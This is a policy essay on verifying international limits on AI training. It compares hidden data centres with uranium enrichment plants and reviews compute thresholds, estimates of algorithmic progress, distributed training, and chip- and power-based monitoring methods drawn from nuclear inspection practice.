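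Deliberate concealment makes these estimates less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but they cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000. They describe the subject as under-investigated and say that how large a facility could stay hidden depends on what intelligence agencies can detect by combining their methods, which is hard to judge from public information. Even a facility of 10,000 would far exceed the limits that Scher and colleagues propose.

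They also infer from ownership records that no hidden cluster could have more than about a million chips, the number whose owners might stay unknown. This limit is sound but not very useful, because satellite imagery already sets a much tighter limit on any single site. A million H100-equivalents would need around a gigawatt, and only two of the sites Epoch lists are that large.

Baker also considers the possibility that the undeclared chips are inside a declared data centre. Satellites would not help, because the declared chips would already explain the building's power and cooling. Ten megawatts is about 1 percent of Abilene's capacity, far less than the error in an estimate made by counting fans. Inspectors would have to go inside, and Baker suggests that they compare the building with its plans, as nuclear inspectors do, and search areas that supposedly contain no chips.

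### A data centre and a centrifuge plant

A uranium enrichment plant is a good comparison, because it is the kind of site that nuclear inspectors have most often failed to find on their own. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU):

$$\text{SWU} = P\,V(x_P) + W\,V(x_W) - F\,V(x_F), \qquad V(x) = (2x-1)\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

Here *P*, *W* and *F* are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and each *x* is the fraction of uranium-235 in the corresponding material. Suppose a plant makes one significant quantity (25 kg of uranium-235) a year at 90 percent enrichment. If it starts from natural uranium and leaves 0.3 percent uranium-235 in the waste, it needs about 5,400 SWU and 6 tonnes of feed a year.

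Modern commercial centrifuges use roughly 50 kilowatt-hours per separative work unit (SWU). At that rate, the plant would consume about 270,000 kilowatt-hours a year, an average of 31 kilowatts. This is consistent with Kemp's cafeteria-sized plant, which would cover a few hundred square metres and run on one generator.

A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws more than 300 times as much power as the centrifuge plant. It uses about 5 kilowatts per square metre, while the plant uses about a tenth of a kilowatt, similar to an ordinary building. The data centre would therefore be far easier to find from orbit.

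A secret data centre could be far smaller if it ran for a year, the time the centrifuge plant takes to make its uranium. About 500 H100s, working at a third of their rated speed, would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in that time. They would use half a megawatt, still about 16 times the power of the centrifuge plant. Under Scher and colleagues' stricter limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, 32 H100s would be enough, using 30 or 40 kilowatts, about the same as the centrifuges. Whether a secret data centre is easier to find than a secret enrichment plant therefore depends largely on the threshold. It is much easier to find under a limit suited to the largest models of recent years, but the difference in power disappears under the strictest proposed limit.

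Nuclear inspectors have a large advantage over AI inspectors once they reach the right building, because uranium leaves particles behind, as it did at the old Iranian sites. A hall that once held AI chips might still have heavy cables and cooling pipes, and old satellite pictures would show when the equipment arrived and left, but the work itself would leave no such trace in the building.

Environmental samples are less useful for finding a site, because somebody usually has to suspect a place before inspectors sample it, as exiles and intelligence agencies did with Natanz and Fordow. An enrichment plant gives searchers one more lead, because its 6 tonnes of uranium have to come from a mine or from someone's declared stock. A data centre needs no controlled material after its chips arrive, only electricity.

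### Looking for chips or for buildings

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that monitors should concentrate on chips and their supply chain rather than rely on detecting secret data centres. They argue that covert sites may be hard to find, and that developers are learning to spread a training run over several data centres, so many modest sites can work as one. They add that chips are closer than buildings to the activity an agreement would restrict, and that few companies can make them. They would still monitor data centres, but expect chip tracking to be more reliable.

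Their argument is about a government that cheats. Without an agreement, they expect large training runs to take place in a few large data centres, where anybody can see them. Under an agreement, a violator would have good reason to use smaller sites, and they mention 5,000 chips as a number that might contribute to a forbidden run. On that view, Epoch's success in mapping the biggest sites is poor evidence of how well a search would work under an agreement, because the agreement would change what people built.

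*Verifying International Agreements on AI* supports part of this. It says that dividing AI development among smaller clusters weakens some methods of detecting them, but that whistleblower programmes and records of who has held each chip could still work. Those records can cover chips in a warehouse as well as chips in a gigawatt campus, and an informant can report a site that has no visible cooling towers.

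The case for tracking chips is strong for those that have yet to leave the factory, but weaker for those already sold. Scher and Thiergart would first locate existing chips through declarations and physical inspections, then monitor them with cameras or on-chip mechanisms. This would miss undeclared chips, such as those smuggled into China. To find them, governments would have to search for the buildings that house them, question people or persuade the owners to come forward.

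The two methods can also limit what remains hidden. Suppose a million H100-equivalents are missing, and satellites have ruled out any secret site with more than 10,000. If the missing chips are all in use, they must be spread across at least a hundred sites. If each site has an independent 5 percent chance of being exposed in a year, the chance that at least one is exposed is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or over 99 percent. A government trying to hide a whole industry would probably be caught, but one that needs only a single such site for a violation would have a 5 percent chance of being caught that year.

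## How much computing power a violation needs

The more computing a violation takes, the bigger a secret data centre has to be. For a bomb, the equivalent requirement is fissile material, and physics sets a minimum. Below a certain mass a chain reaction dies out, and clever design can reduce that mass only so far. Even critics who think the IAEA's significant quantity is too high put the minimum at about an eighth of it. Cheaper enrichment has shrunk the plant a bomb programme needs, but it hasn't reduced the amount of uranium a bomb takes.

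AI has no known equivalent minimum. Scher and Thiergart use the common estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. That ninefold drop is larger than the range of disagreement about the significant quantity.

### The published limits

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set a limit on training. One is the draft by Scher and colleagues. The other three, all from 2025, are a paper on compute governance by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

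| Proposal | Training banned above | Monitoring or licence required above | Time for 10,000 H100s to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP, or 16 H100s | 3 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | not specified | 29 days |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | 8 years |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second | 8 years |

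The times are based on each H100 doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40 percent of its rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Scher and colleagues assume about 2.5 times as much, because they expect a violator to use the faster 8-bit format and a larger share of the chip's rated speed. They call their assumption realistic but optimistic, so a real violator's speed would probably be between the two figures.

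Miotti and colleagues would also ban any cluster faster than 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, which is roughly 10,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. A cluster of that size would take eight years to reach their limit on total compute, so the speed limit is the main constraint. Aguirre's speed limit is ten times higher, and a cluster at that limit could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in under ten months.

Many developers have already trained models above the strictest limit. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models that had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, including DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴. They chose a low limit because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and to leave a margin for better algorithms.

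The largest training runs use much more computing power. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training xAI's model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, half the loosest limit in the table. Companies rarely publish such figures now, but what they could do can be estimated from their hardware. At the same speed per H100-equivalent, OpenAI's site at Abilene could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about four weeks and 10²⁴ in about 40 minutes.

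### How quickly a limit goes out of date

Suppose a violator wants a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today. The number of chip-days (one H100 running for one day) is

$$\frac{10^{24}}{4\times10^{14}\times 86{,}400} \approx 29{,}000$$

or 29 days on 1,000 chips. If efficiency improves threefold a year, then after three years the same result takes a twenty-seventh of the computing. That is about 1,070 chip-days, or 11 days on 100 chips, a cluster far too small for satellites to pick out.

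Some published estimates of the yearly improvement are much higher than threefold. The last column below shows how long it would take, at the same rates, for the computing power needed for a different capability to fall from 10²⁷ FLOP today to 10²⁴.

| Improvement per year | Chip-days needed after three years | Time on 100 H100s | Years for 10²⁷ FLOP to fall to 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1,070 | 11 days | 6.3 |
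| 6-fold | 134 | 32 hours | 3.9 |
| 10-fold | 29 | 7 hours | 3.0 |
| 20-fold | 3.6 | 52 minutes | 2.3 |
| 60-fold | 0.13 | 2 minutes | 1.7 |

The bottom rows are hard to believe as forecasts, since they imply that in three years a hundred chips could train a model like DeepSeek-V3 in minutes. But even the threefold rate would shrink the cluster needed for a violation from one that inspectors might find to one that they probably wouldn't, so the accuracy of these estimates matters.

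### Where the estimates come from

In an early OpenAI study, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that matching AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition program from 2012, took 44 times less computing power by 2019. That is an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 paper on language models by Ho, Besiroglu and others. It covers only pre-training, the long initial run in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and not post-training, when developers teach it to follow instructions and solve problems.

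Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about sixfold. They combined 1,324 test results from 179 models into a single capability score, *C*, for each model, and assumed that

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

where *F* is the training compute, *k* is how much capability extra compute buys, and *b* stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of e^(Δ*b*/*k*). To find *k*, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because within each generation Meta had used the same training recipe at different sizes. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, and e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6.

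The result depends heavily on *k*, which Ho and colleagues estimated from just 12 models. Estimating *k* from Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold yearly improvement, while Llama 3.1 alone gives twentyfold. They distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to drop it, and their full range is from no improvement to fiftyfold. When they looked at the most efficient models rather than the most capable ones, their central estimate rose to ninefold.

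The highest rate in the table comes from a 2025 Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) paper, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Its author, Scher, also co-wrote the draft agreement. For each of several scores on an index that averages ten AI tests, he found the least computing any model had used to reach that score, and measured how fast this minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by his own judgement was 57-fold, which he rounds to 60.

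This method is simple but very noisy. The rates for individual scores ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold. A commenter on Scher's full post thought this spread showed the method was unreliable, and attributed it to two models whose developers had used unusually large amounts of computing. Scher removed both and found that the median stayed at 16-fold while the average fell to 44-fold. The commenter withdrew that objection but still thought the figures were too high, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to the tests. Scher's overall estimate is twentyfold, with an 80 percent range of twofold to 200-fold.

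In September 2025, DeepSeek released a model trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher predicted that within a year somebody would match its score on the index with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP. If so, a score that took a run above the draft agreement's limit in 2025 would take one well below it in 2026. The index's publisher has since revised it, so the forecast is hard to check.

The two 2025 studies had different aims. Ho and colleagues wanted to isolate the effect of the final training run, so their main estimate excludes models that had learned from the output of larger ones. Scher measured how quickly others catch up once somebody has reached a given capability, and included those models. His choice suits a monitor better, since a violator would use any existing model that helped. But it explains little of the gap between the two figures, because Ho and colleagues got similar results when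 they included those models, as Scher's full post points out. The difference in method probably explains more. When Ho and colleagues tried a method much like Scher's in an appendix, their median was about tenfold, although they considered it unreliable.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these and other estimates and gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range of twofold to fiftyfold. The reviewer, who co-wrote some of the studies, calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". One critic has calculated that the true rate could be as low as a ninth of the rate one of those studies found.

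The review also suggests that the average rate may not apply to small clusters, because some improvements help more as training runs get larger. In one set of experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If this pattern is common, part of the measured progress is available only to people with a lot of chips, and the table overstates what a small violator could do. However, the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of the limit in the strictest proposed ban.

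I would treat threefold as a cautious planning figure and tenfold as quite possible.

An inspectorate that planned for a threefold yearly fall would therefore be planning for something near the low end of the evidence.

### Spreading a run over many sites

A violator could also split the training across many small clusters. In ordinary training, the chips exchange results after every step, so developers put them close together. Newer methods let each cluster train its own copy of the model for perhaps a hundred steps before the clusters exchange compressed updates and average them.

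In late 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect used such a method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 112 H100s across three continents. The run took about 6 × 10²² FLOP. The company reported that the chips kept 83 percent of their normal working speed with sites spread around the world, and 96 percent with all sites in the United States. In 2026, Covenant-72B's developers reported training the 72-billion-parameter model over the internet with roughly 5 × 10²³ FLOP, about eight times as much as INTELLECT-1. Google had trained a much larger model, Gemini Ultra, across several data centres in 2023, but over its own fast network.

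The Covenant run used about half the computing power that Scher and colleagues would allow, and about a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. Distributed training is therefore a serious problem for the strictest limit but, so far, a minor one for the loosest.

If a violator split 1,000 H100s among 63 sites of no more than 16 chips each, and training slowed by 17 percent, the 29-day run would take 35 days. No single site would be large enough to need declaring under the draft agreement. The run would still be a violation, because the draft counts networked chips as one cluster, but inspectors would have to discover that the sites were connected.

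The draft also limits the memory of an undeclared cluster to 1,280 GB. With these methods, each site normally has to hold the whole model, and training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. The limit therefore allows a model of up to about 80 billion parameters, just enough for one the size of Covenant-72B. A violator could not train much larger models this way unless someone found a way to split the model between sites.

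Using more sites also makes the violator more likely to be caught. If each site has an independent 5 percent chance of being exposed in a year, the chance that at least one of the 63 is exposed during the 35 days is about 27 percent.

### What published models save

A violator can start from an existing model. Anyone can download DeepSeek-V3's weights, the numbers that training produced, and so avoid about 87,000 chip-days of training. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from using models that are already public, so their draft would limit further training instead. It treats any training of a model that existed before the agreement as post-training, and bans it above 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the main limit.

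Reaching that lower limit takes about 2,900 chip-days, which is 29 days on 100 H100s or six months on 16. The gain from post-training could be large. Epoch AI cites an estimate that a single post-training improvement usually helps a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. By another estimate, the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, achieved a gain of about tenfold on some science and mathematics tests. But developers have already applied many of these techniques to the models they publish, so a violator would need new ones to achieve a similar further gain.

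A violator can also use a published model for distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities for 3 percent of its training compute. Reproducing what a published model can do therefore takes little compute, but this is of limited use to someone who can download the model. Distillation alone does not make the smaller model more capable than the larger one, so published weights help a violator most when the agreement bans capabilities only slightly beyond those already public.

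### The growing needs of the leaders

The falling requirement is less alarming if the concern is keeping up with the leading companies. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the training compute of frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year. A group that stays at 1,000 chips can reproduce more and more of the leaders' past work, but it still falls behind them. Matching the current leaders takes a cluster that would be very hard to hide.

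Recent experience weakens this argument a little. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over the year before its review without much growth in training compute. OpenAI's GPT-5, released a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well with about a fifth of the training compute. Epoch doubts that algorithms improved that much in a month, since OpenAI may already have been more efficient than xAI. Either way, the company with the most computing power did not have a clear lead.

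The larger problem is that an agreement could let a secret project catch up with the leaders and eventually pass them. If the agreement stopped the biggest training runs but didn't stop algorithms from improving, the leaders would stand still while a secret project could continue to advance. Based on the last column of the table above, catching up might take roughly six years at the threefold rate, or three at the tenfold rate, for a capability at the loosest limit.

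Whether this defeats monitoring depends on what a government fears. If it mainly fears a rival's advantage, it needs to detect only projects large enough to compete with its own. If it fears a particular capability, such as the ability to design a biological weapon, it needs to detect any project that can reach that capability, even one whose owner is far behind the leaders.

Scher and colleagues would deal with this partly by lowering the limits. In an emergency, the head of their technical body could change the limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. Developers would have to submit their code and data before any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, which would give the technical body some warning of what smaller runs can achieve. That warning might come too late if the advance were sudden. Ho, Besiroglu and others estimated in 2024 that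 the transformer alone cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

### Research that needs few chips

Researchers often find better algorithms using very little hardware. The Google researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 trained their largest version on eight chips in three and a half days. The largest of the transformer experiments that Epoch describes used 10¹⁸ FLOP, which would take one H100 about 42 minutes. Inspectors could not use a chip register to tell work on that scale from a student project.

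It is harder to know whether an idea will still work in a large model. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* separates advances that depend on large amounts of computing from those that do not. It puts the transformer's gain at 10- to 50-fold at large scale, while multi-query attention brought no gain in training. Some of the scale-dependent advances barely helped or reduced performance in the researchers' tests. An OpenAI researcher who helped to train GPT-4.5 likewise says that many ideas look good at small scale and then disappoint. A secret group with a few chips could therefore produce many promising ideas but would struggle to tell which ones were worth a large training run.

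A violator may be able to avoid many of the enormous test runs that a new design needs by improving its training data instead. In its review, Epoch suspects that most recent gains came from better data. Much of that work consists of filtering text or having existing models write new examples, which takes people and inference. Scher and Thiergart add that algorithmic progress is mostly intellectual work, which AI systems might take over fairly early. If they did, inspectors would have to check inference as well as interview people.

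### Monitoring researchers and weapons scientists

Because small experiments are hard to detect, Scher and colleagues would also monitor the people who do them. Each country would set up an agency to stay in touch with researchers, punish banned work and take reports of accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to work on restricted subjects, track their employment and place auditors in some organisations. Only two of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include tracking researchers' employment, and Scher co-wrote both.

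The number of people to watch depends on where the line is drawn.

 

Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to frontier work. The main AI conferences attract about 70,000 people, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Governments could plausibly keep track of the technical staff at the top companies, but not of everyone capable of running a small experiment.

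Scher and colleagues find several precedents in the treatment of nuclear scientists. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, paid former Soviet weapons researchers to do peaceful work so they would not sell their skills elsewhere. Under the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. In 1979, the government sued to stop a magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether that was constitutional.

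Controls on nuclear weapons scientists were easier to apply than controls on AI researchers would be, because most weapons scientists worked for governments, in closed laboratories, and their employers already knew who they were. AI researchers mostly work for private companies or universities, change jobs often and have published much of what they know. Controls on fissile material also provided a second line of defence against nuclear violations, whereas an AI researcher with a much more efficient training method might need too few chips for monitors to track.

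The draft agreement also has a different aim from American secrecy law, which restricted who could learn about nuclear weapons while research on them continued in government laboratories. The agreement would stop the restricted AI research everywhere, including in the two countries that lead it, so neither government could keep its best researchers working on the same problems in secure laboratories. Each would have to find them other work, as the centre did for Soviet scientists, but at salaries competitive with those at AI companies.

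Inspectors might still detect banned research when someone used its results. They would check that the code for permitted runs above 10²² FLOP contained only methods on an approved list, and an unfamiliar technique would suggest that someone had done banned research. This check would catch a careless developer who declared the run. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a secret effort with many researchers and chips, but they concede that a project to develop a different kind of AI might involve only a few people and ordinary hardware.

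## Whether inspectors can check a known data centre without learning its secrets

Inspectors gain little from reading the code for a declared training run unless they also know that the chips ran that code and nothing else. A cluster of 10,000 H100s can serve customers in the morning and train a forbidden model in the afternoon, and its racks look the same throughout. To tell the difference, inspectors have to learn something about the computation, which contains the model's weights and the methods that produced them, the secrets its owner most wants to protect.

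### Shavit's protocol

Much of the later work builds on a scheme by Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, named after a DeepMind language model. It works roughly like this:

1. While a chip is working, its firmware (built-in control software) occasionally logs a snapshot of the weights in its memory. The log can hold a hash, which is a short fingerprint calculated from the weights. Anyone with the original weights can recalculate the hash, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the weights.
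2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the code, the settings and copies of the weights at intervals.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, read their logs and ask the developer to match each snapshot to a declared run.
4. Inspectors re-run random segments of the transcript. They start from one saved set of weights, apply the declared data and code, and see whether they arrive close to the next saved set. They do this on a cluster that both sides trust, so that the weights stay secret.

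A snapshot that matches no transcript points to a hidden run. If every snapshot matches, the transcripts show how much compute each run used and whether it broke the rules.

A worked example shows how many chips inspectors need to examine. Suppose a site has *N* chips, a forbidden run uses *m* of them for *t* days, and each chip logs a snapshot at random about once a day. The chance that a chip in the run has logged at least one snapshot of it is 1 − e^(−*t*). If inspectors examine *n* chips, their chance of finding the run is

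$$P = 1 - \left[1 - \frac{m}{N}\left(1 - e^{-t}\right)\right]^n$$

The table applies this to a run of 10²⁵ FLOP at a site with 100,000 H100s, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second.

| Chips in the forbidden run | Length of the run | Chips to examine for a 90 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.9 days | 1 |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 22 |
| 1,000 | 290 days | about 230 |

A violator is least likely to be caught if it uses a few chips for a long time, but a longer run also lets inspectors visit more often before it ends. If they examined 22 chips a month, they would have about an 86 percent chance of catching the 1,000-chip run before it ended.

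Sampling is easier than preventing tampering. A developer who could rewrite the firmware could stop it from logging anything. A developer might also fake a transcript, for instance by choosing data that makes each re-run segment match the transcript even though the real run was different. Shavit did not solve this spoofing problem, or the problem of checking models that generate their own training data during training.

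### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 paper by Baker and colleagues, divides the inspectors' work into four tasks: confirming that declared work happened as declared, that it obeyed the rules, that known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that there are no hidden clusters. A cheat will exploit whichever task the inspectors do worst, so the whole system is only about as reliable as their work on that task.

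The paper proposes six largely independent layers, each of which could in principle do all four jobs.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed records of their own work | Researchers have repeatedly broken such features |
| Network taps | Devices record samples of the data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need new hardware beside the chips |
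| Analogue sensors | Devices measure power use, and trusted chips re-run samples of the declared work | Small violations can hide in the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted communications | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

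The last three layers need no new technology, and the nuclear record gives some reason to trust informants and intelligence. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. They found a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but many of those solutions have not been built. Their analysis covers work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, so little of it applies to the smallest violations that other proposals would ban.

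### Chips that report on themselves

The on-chip layer relies mainly on two existing features. Secure boot prevents a chip from starting with unapproved system software. Confidential computing runs a program in encrypted form, so even the machine's owner cannot read it, then signs a statement of what software the chip loaded. With both, a chip could certify that a particular model came from particular code and data, which is more than any outside device can observe.

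Nvidia already sells part of this. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that encrypts the links between several GPUs as well as the data inside each one. A customer can check the signed report remotely before sending the machine any data. Britain's AI Security Institute has used confidential computing in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined to test AI models without exposing confidential material.

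These products protect a customer from a cloud company, which is much easier than satisfying two rival governments. The chain of signatures ends with the manufacturer, so China would have to trust Nvidia and the United States would have to trust Huawei. The signed report also covers only the software that someone chose to run this way, but inspectors would need a complete record, including any work the operator would rather not report.

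Hardware security also has a poor record. Baker and colleagues note that a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's certified security modules in 2020. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's comparable technologies in 2024. Manufacturers often cannot repair a flaw in a finished chip, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The world now has several times as much computing power as those chips provide.

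In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they were to being ready for use. The ones that treaties need most, such as meters that count a chip's operations, were the least mature. Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters that can do this, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and the chip's owner can access them through the firmware. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take between 18 months and four years to develop, then another four years to spread widely enough.

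### Devices that watch the chips

Off-chip devices can be much simpler than an AI chip, so both governments could examine the design and take random samples apart. Operators could also add some of them to existing data centres. Their readings would go to a trusted cluster for analysis. The inspectors would supply and guard its computers, while the host country would control the surrounding room and everything that left it. The cluster might send out only "pass" or "fail".

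Baker and colleagues list building such clusters among the unfinished work, and Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

Sensors could also support what both papers call compute accounting. The operator declares its jobs, and inspectors work out how many chip-hours those jobs should have taken. Any chip-hours left over are equivalent to "material unaccounted for" in nuclear inspections.

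Inspectors can count chips exactly, but they can't measure chip-hours without some error. OpenAI's site at Abilene can supply about 370 million H100-days of computing a year. A forbidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 290,000 H100-days, or 0.08 percent of that, which is too little to detect in accounts with a 1 percent error. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take nearly 8 percent and should be detectable. Inspectors might therefore be able to enforce the loosest limits set out so far by accounting for compute, but at the biggest sites they couldn't enforce the strict ones unless they could also recognise what kind of work the chips were doing.

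### What researchers had tested by late 2026

Most of the experiments published in 2026 try to recognise training from the outside. During training, a chip updates the model's weights after each batch of data, which doesn't happen when it is serving customers. Each update changes how much electricity the chip draws.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around a GPU's power cables. Their program separated training from inference and from non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even on families of models it had not seen before. Detection fell to between 48 and 88 percent when the operator mixed other work with a light form of training that changes only a small set of added weights. A second test, which looks for the dip in current at each update, raised it to at least 98 percent.

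Inspectors could also use readings from the chips themselves. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses figures that Nvidia's GPUs already report. It contrasts them with WAVE, a more detailed method that identified inference jobs with 87 to 93 percent accuracy but made the jobs take at least 13 times as long. According to Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), Rahman and Tajdari reached 98 percent accuracy with readings of chip activity across nine types of GPU, but only 43 percent against one method of disguise. An operator who controls the machine might also falsify its readings, while those from an outside probe are harder to falsify.

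Kimpson published a different approach in late November. He recorded the current during permitted work and had a program flag anything that looked different, instead of teaching it to recognise training. The program therefore needed no examples of cheating. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of five-second samples of training, including training disguised in five different ways. It also caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds.

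This is the best result so far, but it comes from a single H200 chip running a model with 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than DeepSeek-V3. Kimpson did not test the detector against an operator who studies it and adjusts the disguise. The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, probes on 1,000 chips would produce about 2,700 false alarms a day. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, though, and inspectors could ignore any that didn't appear on many chips at once, since a large training run uses many chips.

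The recording of permitted work is the obvious thing for a cheating operator to tamper with. Kimpson added 18 samples of training, about a minute and a half, to the 340 samples that set the alarm level. The program then missed one kind of hidden training completely and raised no alarm on permitted work. Testing it with ordinary training did not expose the fault, because it still detected ordinary training. Inspectors would have to control what the chips were doing during the recording, or make the recording on their own hardware, which might not match the operator's.

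Metering a whole building's power use would be less intrusive than putting a probe on every chip. When thousands of chips train an AI system together, they alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) concludes, from a mathematical model of a data centre, that an outside meter can detect this rhythm and that hiding it is expensive. Nobody can be sure of either conclusion until someone tests it at a real site with ordinary customers.

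*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that sits on every link between a data centre and the outside world and fingerprints all the data that passes through. Inspectors could later ask the operator to reproduce a particular answer from the declared model. The device does not re-run answers itself, so this would require a separate trusted cluster. The device would not stop a hidden training run inside the building, but it would make the finished model harder to get out.

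*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way to do the re-running. It divides training and inference into blocks that a customer can check separately and in parallel. The results only have to agree within a tolerance, because different chips round numbers slightly differently. The method is meant for customers checking an AI company's work, and a government trying to hide a training run would have far more reason than a company to look for ways to exploit that tolerance.

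### Reinforcement learning

Telling training from inference matters less if a developer can do most of the training by running inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Developers use this method to teach models to reason and to operate software. Generating the attempts is ordinary inference, so only the weight adjustments look like training.

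A violator could split reinforcement learning between two sites. Suppose a run needs 10,000 H100s, and nine-tenths of the work consists of the model's attempts at tasks. The violator could run the attempts in a declared data centre and adjust the weights at a secret site with 1,000 H100s. The secret site would draw about a megawatt and be much harder to find than one with all 10,000. A power probe in the declared data centre would correctly identify the work there as inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that restrictions that treat training and inference differently may therefore do little to slow reinforcement learning.

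Re-running samples of the output is a better check, because the attempts come from a model the developer hasn't declared. If 1 percent of the site's answers came from that model, inspectors who re-ran about 230 random answers would have a 90 percent chance of including at least one of them. Recognising it could be difficult if the undeclared model differed only slightly from the declared one. A network tap might also detect new weights arriving from the secret site.

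Reinforcement learning also makes Shavit's transcripts harder to check. In ordinary training the data exist before the run starts, so a developer can hand over a fixed list. In reinforcement learning the model produces the data during the run, often by interacting with other software, and inspectors would have to reproduce those interactions as well.

Kimpson's recordings include no reinforcement learning, and monitoring inference is less developed in general. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates using power measurements to monitor inference as speculative, its lowest grade, and finds no company that sells a way to measure the energy used to produce each answer.

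### How nuclear inspectors protect secrets

Nuclear inspectors can often check what they need to without seeing how a plant works. Uranium-235 gives off gamma rays of a known energy, so inspectors can measure the enrichment of uranium in a closed cylinder by holding a detector against it. In 2016, the IAEA began using a monitor at Natanz that took such readings continuously from gas in the pipes. Centrifuge designs are secret for both commercial and military reasons. In the early 1980s, countries with centrifuge plants reached a compromise with the IAEA that lets inspectors make a limited number of short-notice visits to the centrifuge halls, under rules that protect the designs.

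Seals and cameras reveal even less. A seal shows only whether someone has opened a container, and doesn't have to keep them out. Ansari thinks AI hardware should likewise have to show evidence of tampering rather than prevent it, since no chip can resist a determined government for ever.

Warheads are a closer match for AI models, because the measurement that proves a warhead is real would also reveal its design. Engineers responded with the information barrier, a sealed box containing a radiation detector and a simple computer. The box takes the full measurement but shows only a green or a red light. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed such equipment to check plutonium from dismantled weapons, for example to confirm that a container held more than an agreed mass of weapons-grade plutonium. They built prototypes but never carried out the inspections. Britain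 and Norway later built an information barrier together.

No arms treaty has used an information barrier to confirm that a warhead is genuine. New START inspectors carried neutron detectors, but used them to confirm that certain objects were not nuclear, which reveals much less.

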